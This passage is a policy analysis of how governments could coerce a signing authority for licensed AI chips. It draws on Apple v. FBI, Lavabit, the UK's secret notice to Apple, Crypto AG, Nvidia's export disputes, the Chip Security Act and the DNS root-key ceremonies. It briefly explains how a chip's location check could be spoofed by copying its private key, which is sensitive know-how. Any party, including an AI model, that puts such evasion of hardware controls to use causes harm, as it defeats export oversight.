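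Pym relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. It lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", provided the writs fit established legal principles. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Judges now consider how closely a company is connected with the case, how much an order would burden it, and whether the authorities need its help.

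In the US Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors argued that Apple met all three tests. They said Apple was close to the case because it still controlled which software ran on phones it had sold. By Apple's own estimate, the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and nobody else could sign the result. Prosecutors added that the software would contain the unique number of Farook's phone, and that changing the number to attack another phone would invalidate the signature.

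Apple (2016) replied that no court had used the Act to make a company build something it considered dangerous. It said that technicians in the older telephone cases had spent minutes with tools the companies already used. Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander testified that once the software existed, adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take only minutes. The FBI's director had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts for more phones. Apple also pointed to CALEA, a 1994 law that bars law enforcement from dictating the design of certain communications services. Prosecutors answered that the law did not cover the iPhone's operating system.

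Apple's lawyers also called the order "compelled speech", as Fortune (2016) reported. Freedom to Tinker (2016), a technology policy blog, summarises a version of this argument in which a digital signature is a form of signature, and the government cannot make people sign a statement they don't believe. The EFF, a digital-rights group, made this argument to the court on behalf of 46 technologists. Prosecutors doubted that functional code deserved the protection given to speech.

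No appeals court settled the dispute. The day before the March hearing, the government asked to delay it because an outsider had offered a way into the phone. A week later the government said it had read the data and dropped the case. In New York, another magistrate judge had ruled on 29 February that the Act did not authorise a similar order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. The government appealed to a higher judge, then withdrew in April after someone supplied the passcode. The two magistrate judges reached opposite results, and neither ruling binds any other court.

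A chip authority would find it harder than Apple to resist such an order. Apple would have needed weeks to write the software, but an authority could sign one more licence in a fraction of a second. Apple could claim that its involvement ended with the sale, whereas a chip authority would exist to control chips after they were sold. CALEA would probably not help an authority that did not carry messages. If the authority were a federal agency, it would have no free-speech rights against the federal government.

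A signer could still argue, as Apple did, that what it signed might leak and work on other devices. This argument is strong against signing altered firmware that every chip of one model would accept, but weak against a licence that names a single chip.

The Act's wording requires an order to support a case already before the court, such as a search warrant. A judge might order the authority to sign a program so that the FBI could examine a seized server, but a president who wanted to shut down a foreign company's chips would need a different law.

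### Hand over the key

Prosecutors explained in a footnote that they had not asked for Apple's signing key because they thought Apple would like that even less, but that handing it over remained an alternative if Apple preferred. The footnote cited the case of Lavabit, a small email service whose owner, Ladar Levison, had lost a fight over its private keys. Apple treated the footnote as a threat with "catastrophic" implications for security.

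According to the appeal court's opinion in *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), a magistrate judge allowed the FBI on 28 June 2013 to collect data about one customer's email traffic, though not the contents of the messages. The customer was presumably Edward Snowden, according to Just Security. Levison eventually let the FBI install its device, but encryption made most of what it collected useless.

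Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 users, so the keys that would reveal one customer's traffic would reveal everyone's. Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what a hostile company gave it.

A district judge then ordered Levison to produce the keys by 2 August. Levison supplied them as an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Levison handed over usable keys two days later and also closed Lavabit.

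The appeal court upheld the sanctions in April 2014 because Levison had not raised his main legal arguments in the lower court. As the EFF points out, the court therefore did not decide whether the government can force a provider to disclose its private keys.

Lavabit's keys protected email rather than code, but they also proved the server's identity, so anyone who had them could impersonate the company. A signing authority with one licence key for a million chips would have Lavabit's problem, because a demand prompted by one owner would expose all the others. Giving each batch of chips its own key, as Petrie suggests, would limit the exposure to that batch.

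Levison could print his keys because they were ordinary data. If a key exists only inside a hardware security module, the signer has no file to hand over, but the state could still seize the device, along with the cards and passwords that operate it.

A state would usually have no reason to take the signing key, because an operator under a court order is still an authorised operator, and the hardware security module (HSM) will sign what they submit. The US Department of Justice told the court that Apple could sign the software the FBI wanted without releasing its signing key. A state needs the key only if it wants to sign without the signer's knowledge, or if the signer keeps stalling.

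### Refuse or revoke

Websites prove their identity with certificates, and browsers warn visitors away from sites without a valid one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies sanctioned major Russian banks, and Western certificate issuers revoked some of the banks' certificates. DigiCert went further and stopped issuing certificates to customers linked to Russia or Belarus, although the sanctions then named particular banks, companies and people.

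No judge had to order an issuer to act. US sanctions rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so companies have good reason to refuse more customers than the law requires. Website certificates lasted at most 398 days at the time, so an issuer could cut a customer off within about 13 months by declining to renew, without revoking anything.

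Russia's digital ministry responded in March 2022 by setting up its own certificate authority and offering free replacement certificates. Yandex's browser accepted them, but Chrome and Firefox did not, so many Russians had to change browsers or install the state's root certificate by hand. Russian sites could also look for another foreign issuer.

The owner of a governed AI chip would have neither option, because the root public key is in the silicon and the chip accepts no other. Under existing sanctions law, a US signer would probably commit an offence by issuing a licence to a sanctioned company. The company's chips would then stop working when their current licences expired, without any tampering.

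A demand to withhold a signature is the easiest for a signer to obey. Writing software for the FBI would have taken Apple's engineers weeks, and they might have refused. Withholding a signature takes no work and produces no file that an outside researcher could later examine.

### Keep it secret

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice. These notices require a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance and place it under a gagging order, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The public learned of this one through a leak to the Washington Post.

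The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's cloud storage. According to The Record, the setting creates the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new customers in the UK.

The notice's obligations covered iCloud users worldwide, according to a tribunal document quoted in Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*. The document relied on "assumed facts", which let lawyers discuss the notice in open court without the government admitting it existed. After protests from Washington, the Home Office issued a new notice limited to British users. In October 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's case against the first notice,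 according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists five grounds:

- The government may not order the interception of communications outside the UK.
- The law does not let it dictate which security features a company offers.
- It did not consult Apple properly before issuing the notice.
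- The notice interferes disproportionately with human rights.
- The government has discriminated against Apple by treating other technology companies differently.

The tribunal plans to hear the first three in public and the fourth in private. It will hear the fifth in a closed session, which claimants may not attend, so Apple would miss the argument over its complaint of unfair treatment.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served a notice on Apple. Official confirmation took nearly two years, a leak and several lawsuits. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows", as quoted in Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret*. The same day they handed down two more judgments that will stay unpublished. The notice still stands, and a final hearing is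 expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

A similar gag on a chip signer would be most dangerous if it accompanied an order to sign. Data centres install new firmware because they trust the signature, and a gagged signer could not warn their owners that it had produced an update for an intelligence service.

Apple could design a service in which only the customer had the key, leaving Apple with nothing to hand over. A chip signing authority could not do this, because giving its key to the chip's owner would mean losing control of the chip. Apple could also withdraw a feature from one country and leave its customers there with working phones. If a chip authority withdrew from a country to escape an order, the chips there would run out of licences.

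### Let us own you

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had many of the machines weakened so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

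Most employees knew nothing about it. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although he did not know who owned the company. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought its machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about it since 1993.

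Ownership spared the agencies a court hearing and the risk that a company like Lavabit would resist, and it lasted far longer than any of the orders described above. The owners of Crypto AG had to build weaknesses into most machines before shipping them, but a state that secretly owned a chip signer could also approve altered firmware for chips that customers have been using for years.

A chip authority could publish the names of its shareholders and let outsiders inspect its code, but neither would be a complete defence. The agencies hid their purchase behind a foundation in Liechtenstein, so a list of shareholders might not have named them.

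### What the statutes cover

Apart from the All Writs Act, the most likely American basis for an order is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 101 lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for that purpose. Another section protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break other contracts.

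The Defense Production Act would clearly cover an order to issue licences to a military supplier before anyone else. It is less clear whether the power to allocate services lets a president deny licences to a particular customer, or make a company sign firmware it considers unsafe. President Biden cited the Act in October 2023 when he required companies to report on large AI training runs, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

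In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue notices requiring telecommunications operators to maintain the ability to assist with warrants, including by removing "electronic protection" that they have applied to communications or data. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, usually a retired senior judge, must approve it. The Act defines telecommunications operators broadly, so a company that rents out AI chips through a cloud service would very probably be covered. An organisation that only signs chip licences might not be, because it carries no communications. It could also argue that a signature check controls which programs run and does not protect anyone's data.

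Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 explicitly covers companies that supply certain software, devices or components likely to be used in Australia, so a chip vendor would find it hard to claim exemption. One kind of notice requires a provider to give help it is already able to give, and another requires it to build a new capability. Disclosing a notice without authorisation can bring five years in prison.

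The Act forbids any notice that would make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection. It defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but not one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. An order to hand over a root key would seem to break this rule, since the key works on every chip, while an order to sign altered firmware that runs only on one customer's listed chips might not. If the firmware was intended for one customer but would also run on every other chip of the same model, a court would have to decide whether the intention or the technical effect matters, which is close to what Apple and the FBI disagreed about.

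China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the shortest and vaguest. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The article plainly covers a Chinese chip signer, but it doesn't list what an agency may ask for or provide for a hearing before a judge. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, obtained legal opinions that Chinese law does not require it to install back doors, and the words "in accordance with the law" give that reading some support. Critics reply that this hardly matters if no independent court would back a company that refused. Lawyers also disagree about whether the law applies to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

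### When should a signer obey?

The San Bernardino order had much in its favour. A judge had found probable cause to believe that the phone held evidence of a mass murder. The county that employed Farook owned the phone and had agreed to the search. Apple could have kept the software on its own premises. Prosecutors argued that Congress and the courts, not Apple's "technological fiat", should decide whether a warrant worked. Many people who disliked the order could accept that principle.

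A chip authority that no court could compel would be dangerous. If it refused to renew a hospital's licences because of a clerical error or an official's grudge against the owner, the hospital would need a judge who could order it to sign. If a criminal group were using governed chips to attack a power grid, a court should be able to order the authority to stop renewing the chips' licences. An authority that could ignore such orders could also sell approvals or favour its friends, and nobody could make it stop.

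A signer could still distinguish between orders by how they were made. Orders are easier to defend when an independent judge has heard both sides, when they affect one named target, and when the public can eventually read them. Apple's lawyers asked the court to withdraw its order, but did not claim that Apple could ignore a final one. An authority could commit in advance to contesting secret or sweeping demands, though a gag order might prevent it from showing that it had done so.

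These tests work best for people who live under the court's authority. A foreign company whose chips depended on an American signer would gain little from knowing that an American judge had properly approved an order against it, and it might have no right to be heard. Its own government could see the same lawful order as an attack on the country's computing power and pass a law forbidding any signer with local offices to comply. The signer would then have to break the law of one country or the other.

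## What pressure have governments already put on Nvidia?

Nvidia already signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it is the most likely signer if chip vendors issue licences. There is no public record of a government using a law such as the All Writs Act to make Nvidia sign anything. But since 2025 Beijing has questioned the company about back doors, Washington has asked for a share of its revenue in return for export permission, and Congress has drafted rules for tracking its chips. In November 2026 the US president reportedly pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive.

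### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, PC Gamer reported. The H20 is a less powerful GPU that Nvidia made to sell in China under US export rules. The US government had halted the sales, but agreed that month to let them resume after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for it, according to CPO Magazine.

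The regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It published no evidence that the H20 had any, but eleven weeks earlier US lawmakers had introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia denied the allegation and published a blog post in English and Chinese. The company had a lot of revenue at stake, having said that the halt in H20 sales lowered its revenue forecast by about $8 billion.

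Customers must take much of this denial on trust, because they can't read most of the firmware's source code or replace the firmware with their own. Beijing would have a stronger complaint if chips needed operating licences from an American signer, because the foreign control would be public.

China's commercial leverage over Nvidia has since shrunk, because Nvidia now has less revenue there to lose by siding with Washington. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, China provided $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). By late 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect nothing from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland wrote on 4 December.

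### Export permission for a share of the revenue

In August 2025 the Trump administration said it planned to approve H20 exports in exchange for a share of the revenue, a deal that Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025) mentions. The share was 15%. In December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. President Trump wrote that 25% would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

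The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and some lawyers doubted the arrangement was legal. But Nvidia wanted the sales and had little reason to sue. Apple could fight the FBI's order in court because it lost nothing by refusing, whereas a vendor that needs the government's permission to sell may agree to terms that no court would impose.

The deal also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. Petrie had feared that a vendor would be too reluctant to refuse customers, but the US regulator itself approved many sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites records showing that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers. Tencent had approval for 150,000 of them and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.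 By that date the two chip makers had not yet shipped any of the approved chips, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and his allies defend sales to China by arguing that blocking them hands the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

Nvidia has influenced the government too. Eastland writes that in 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given US companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could send them to China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents had spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's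 lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

In November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what US firms may sell to listed companies. A new rule also requires an export licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These measures mostly affect new shipments. If Megaspeed's chips had needed a new licence every thirty days to keep running, Washington could within a month also have stopped the ones Megaspeed already had. Under such a scheme, every later policy change would apply to chips already in use.

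### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, before Beijing summoned Nvidia. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law, and Congress had not released the final text.

But the Act was close to passing as part of the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other export-control measures. The negotiators needed no other approvals after his, according to Eastland's unnamed sources, who said that the three bills had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. In November Trump had not yet spoken in favour of the three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense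 bill*.

The Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The term sounds like a device inside the chip, but the drafts define it much more broadly. A discussion draft from August 2025, Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, lists four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
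- regular certifications by a US-based company that it can account for all its chips and controls them securely
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce decides can verify a chip's location with significant confidence

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes from a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which begins its definition the same way. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues that inspections should be random, because a smuggler who knows when the next one is due can move the evidence beforehand. Eastland describes the measure in the defence bill as covering "location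 tracking or inventory monitoring". Commerce could therefore satisfy it with inspectors and paperwork, without a signing key.

The August 2025 draft also states that nothing in it requires Commerce to mandate features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a device from working outside a set area). However, this wording doesn't forbid Commerce from demanding a kill switch. The draft gives Commerce two years to study improvements, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and another two to require any it identifies. If the final text keeps this timetable and becomes law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms could become compulsory by about the end of 2030.

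### What a location check can do

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its own private key, and the server times the reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so its timing limits how far away the chip can be. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the Act, described this use of cryptographic challenges in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) and said the check could use technology already in the chips.

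Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, since network congestion also causes delays.

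The owner could cheat by copying the chip's private key onto a computer in Singapore that replies on the chip's behalf, but the owner would have to do this separately for each chip.

Tim Fist, a former engineer who had co-written the CNAS report on governable chips, directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He told Reuters that such checks would show roughly which country a chip is in. Officials could then separate the chips that are very likely in the right place from those worth investigating. He said the export-control agency currently "has no idea" which ones to look into.

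A chip that fails the check keeps working at full speed. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, officials know only that it has stopped replying. In either case, they could send inspectors, prosecute the buyer or block further sales.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and to stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Reuters noted that blocking start-up would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking proposal.

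In November 2026 Foster said he would return to the other idea. According to the Argentine news site Infobae's summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he will propose next year that advanced chips require a licence to operate, and that each chip verify the licence itself. His party takes control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances, though Trump could veto it.

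Foster does not say in that account who would sign the licences. His reference in 2025 to licensing under export controls suggests that Commerce would decide who qualifies. Commerce could either hold the key itself or tell Nvidia whom to approve. If Nvidia held the key, it could sign a licence for a customer Commerce had rejected, and thieves would have one more reason to break into a company that has already lost signing keys.

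Foster also said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could implement the Act's anti-smuggling measures. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, by his account, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account. Even if he is right, the remark was about the Act's measures, so it doesn't establish that Nvidia could quickly build a licence check or would agree to build one.

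### Nvidia's case against kill switches

After the Chinese summons, Nvidia published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that building back doors and kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He noted that Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Like CNAS, he cited the Clipper chip as a warning, but CNAS still wants governable chips, whereas Reber argued that there is no such thing as a good secret back door.

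Some of these objections don't apply to the licensing proposals. Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but buyers of licensed chips would know about the licence beforehand. A scheme limited to data-centre chips would not affect CT scanners.

His other objection is that a control able to disable many chips creates a single point of failure, even if the control is publicly known. This applies to a remote stop order, and also to expiring licences if an attacker can keep the signer offline for long enough.

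Nvidia's firmware key is already a single point of failure, which Reber does not discuss. Someone with that key could sign firmware that disables a GPU, but they would also have to get it installed. If Petrie is right that a firmware update could add a licence check to existing chips, Nvidia's chips lack a kill switch because Nvidia has chosen not to add one, and a government could press the company to do so.

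### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. That December the company presented optional software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that let customers monitor their GPUs and see where the chips were. According to a Vietnam Star repost, Nvidia told CNBC that the software did not let Nvidia or anyone else disable a chip, saying, "There is no kill switch." *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (Converge Digest, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026 and that it can check the integrity of GPUs.

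On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. The records feed audits by the US export-control agency, and the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It said it wanted Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern" and how many.

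Nvidia can argue that this is consistent with Reber's post. He rejected hardware that disables chips, whereas Fleet Intelligence is software that reports on them with customers' knowledge. He had also endorsed software for monitoring and diagnostics. Nvidia could reply that it had not yet released the tool when it claimed it could not track chips. It said on 30 November that the new measures are meant to "combat smuggling and diversion", a goal few people object to.

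The two positions agree on kill switches but conflict on consent. Reber defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", but a neocloud in Malaysia must now use Fleet Intelligence to remain in good standing with Nvidia, and the records it must keep are for a foreign government's auditors. It can still refuse by buying other chips, but few compete with Nvidia's. Stanciuc notes that Eastland and a colleague at Bloomberg called the overhaul a departure from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

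Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for these customers in less than a year, before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act. A licence check that a vendor introduced as an optional feature, perhaps to help customers disable stolen chips, could also become compulsory. The licence check would matter much more, because losing a licence would disable a provider's chips, while removing Fleet Intelligence only puts its relationship with Nvidia at risk.

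### The leadership crisis of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the allegations unfounded and said they were meant to smear Beijing. Huang has said there is no evidence that anyone diverted Nvidia's chips.

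Huang resigned on 12 November. The board said on 17 November it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, Lau and colleagues report. The board said senior US government officials had advised it that his return posed no national security risk. The independent investigation had not finished, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

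None of these reports suggests that anyone sought or obtained Nvidia's signing keys. A chief executive would not normally handle the keys but can appoint and dismiss the people who do. Under the November overhaul, the chief security officer reports directly to Huang, as does a new vice president whose team of former government officials will assess national security risks. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board. A foreign service that gained influence over the head of a signing company could try to get a sympathetic person appointed or a security rule relaxed instead of breaking into an HSM.

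The president's reported intervention also matters for key custody because directors who get a call from the White House have no order to appeal, and the public may never learn what the caller asked for. Apple could contest the FBI's order because a judge had issued it in writing. Trump may have thought Huang was the best person to run the company, and no public report says he wanted anything in return. Five Democratic senators nonetheless said Americans deserved to know why he had intervened "in this extraordinary manner".

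Senators from both parties also want more control over Nvidia. At the hearing on 3 December, Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He worried that Nvidia might put profit ahead of American security. A data-centre owner in Malaysia or Brazil who depended on Nvidia for licences might instead worry that, with enough American oversight, the company would refuse a licence whenever the US government asked.

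## Would an international body be harder to coerce?

A data-centre owner who distrusts both Nvidia and the US government might prefer licences from a body that belongs to no single country, and some of the proposals described earlier leave room for one. The body would still need an office, staff, suppliers and a bank account, and a state could put pressure on any of these. No international body signs licences or code for chips today, so the evidence comes from bodies that control other things states want.

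### The key that signs the internet's root zone

The closest parallel is a key in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The list at the top of the system, called the root zone, records who runs each ending, such as .com, .de or .ru. The root zone has been digitally signed since 2010 so that computers can detect forged answers. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) calls the key at the top of this signing system its single trust anchor.

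The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, is responsible for the root key, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates it. PTI uses the root key only to sign working keys that belong to Verisign, a US company. Verisign uses those working keys to sign the root zone.

PTI brings the root key out at public ceremonies, which anyone can watch online. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists usually four a year, each of which normally approves three months of working keys. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the name under which ICANN and PTI do this work.) Between ceremonies the private key stays in hardware security modules (HSMs) inside a safe. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), using it takes at least seven trusted people:

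- An administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
- Two safe controllers give access to the HSMs and to the cards that activate them.
- Three of the site's seven cryptographic officers unlock safe-deposit boxes with their own physical keys and take out the cards.

The officers must be independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it, so security depends on the boxes, the safes and the people watching.

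IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names fourteen officers, seven for each of two sites, from thirteen countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Iceland. Only one is listed as American. Seven other people hold shares of a secret that PTI would need to restore the key from its backups, and any five can rebuild the secret. One of the seven is from China and has served since 2010. A Russian, Dmitry Burkov, was an officer from 2010 to 2023, so he still held a box key when Ukraine asked ICANN to act against Russian domains.

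The officers make it hard for anyone to use the root key secretly, but they have no say over what is in the root zone. They help approve Verisign's working keys, and Verisign then signs the zone without them. PTI and Verisign would not need the officers' consent to delete .ru. If a chip authority copied this arrangement, officers from many countries would certify a working key every few months, but they would not see the licences that staff signed with it.

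PTI can also hold a ceremony without the officers present in an emergency. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, officers sent their box keys to PTI staff and followed the ceremony by video. PTI approved nine months of working keys that day instead of three. Sixteen days earlier it had changed its policy to allow signatures further ahead than the usual limit of 180 days. The change was sensible, but the committee that approved it is made up of ICANN and PTI representatives, so a government that could press those two organisations might get the rules changed just as quickly.

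### Both key sites are in the United States

PTI keeps the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Until October 2016 the US government also supervised the work under a contract. According to BTW Media's *The IANA Stewardship Transition and the Vanishing Counterparty*, this arrangement let Washington inspect the operator's performance, decline to renew the contract or hold a competition for a new operator.

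The government had announced in March 2014 that it would hand over this role to the "global multi-stakeholder community", in the words of ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016). In practice, this means companies, engineers, governments and civil-society groups. Governments now advise ICANN's board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). But the handover plan left ICANN's legal jurisdiction unchanged, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. The US government gave up its contract, but ICANN remained subject to US courts, border controls and sanctions law.

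Americans who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea over terrorist attacks asked US courts to let them seize those countries' internet domains, .ir, .sy and .kp, from ICANN. A federal judge refused in 2014, and an appeals court agreed in 2016, mainly because a seizure would have harmed other people who depended on those domains and on ICANN's work. The US government took ICANN's side. If the judges had ruled for the plaintiffs, ICANN would have had to obey or be in contempt of court.

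As the host state, the United States could also stop the signing by refusing entry to officers, although nothing suggests that it has considered doing so. If it barred every officer not listed as American, only one could attend a ceremony in Virginia and none in California, but PTI needs three. PTI's rules require it to have an emergency procedure for missing officers. If PTI could neither hold a ceremony nor use that procedure, the existing signatures would run out within months, and computers that check them would start to reject the root zone.

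Some network operators have asked ICANN to move one of its two sites to a country such as Switzerland or Singapore, which would require changing a clause in its contract with PTI. One operator urged others to propose this in a 2025 review of the contract. The board approved the review team's four recommendations that September, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, but both sites were still in the United States in late 2026. A foreign site would help if US courts or police closed the other one, but ICANN, PTI and Verisign would still be American organizations.

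### The October 2026 replacement

A body needs to be able to replace its key if a state obtains it. The DNS root key has changed only twice, in October 2018 and on 11 October 2026, and both changes were planned.

PTI generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, to give operators 21 months to install it before PTI began signing with it. Those operators are mostly internet providers and companies that run resolvers, the systems that look up names for users. ICANN (2026) warned them that a resolver without the new key might stop finding websites.

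The key change mostly went well. ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the switch as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outage, but it described two smaller problems. One administrator's older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up, and an ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key. PTI will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plans to delete it in April.

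CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by staff of Verisign and ICANN, describes problems with two earlier attempts to replace the root zone key. The first replacement was delayed from 2017 to 2018. PTI generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it after the maker of its HSMs decided to discontinue them. The maker's reasons were commercial, but a state that wanted to obstruct a signing body could try to get the same result by pressuring its supplier.

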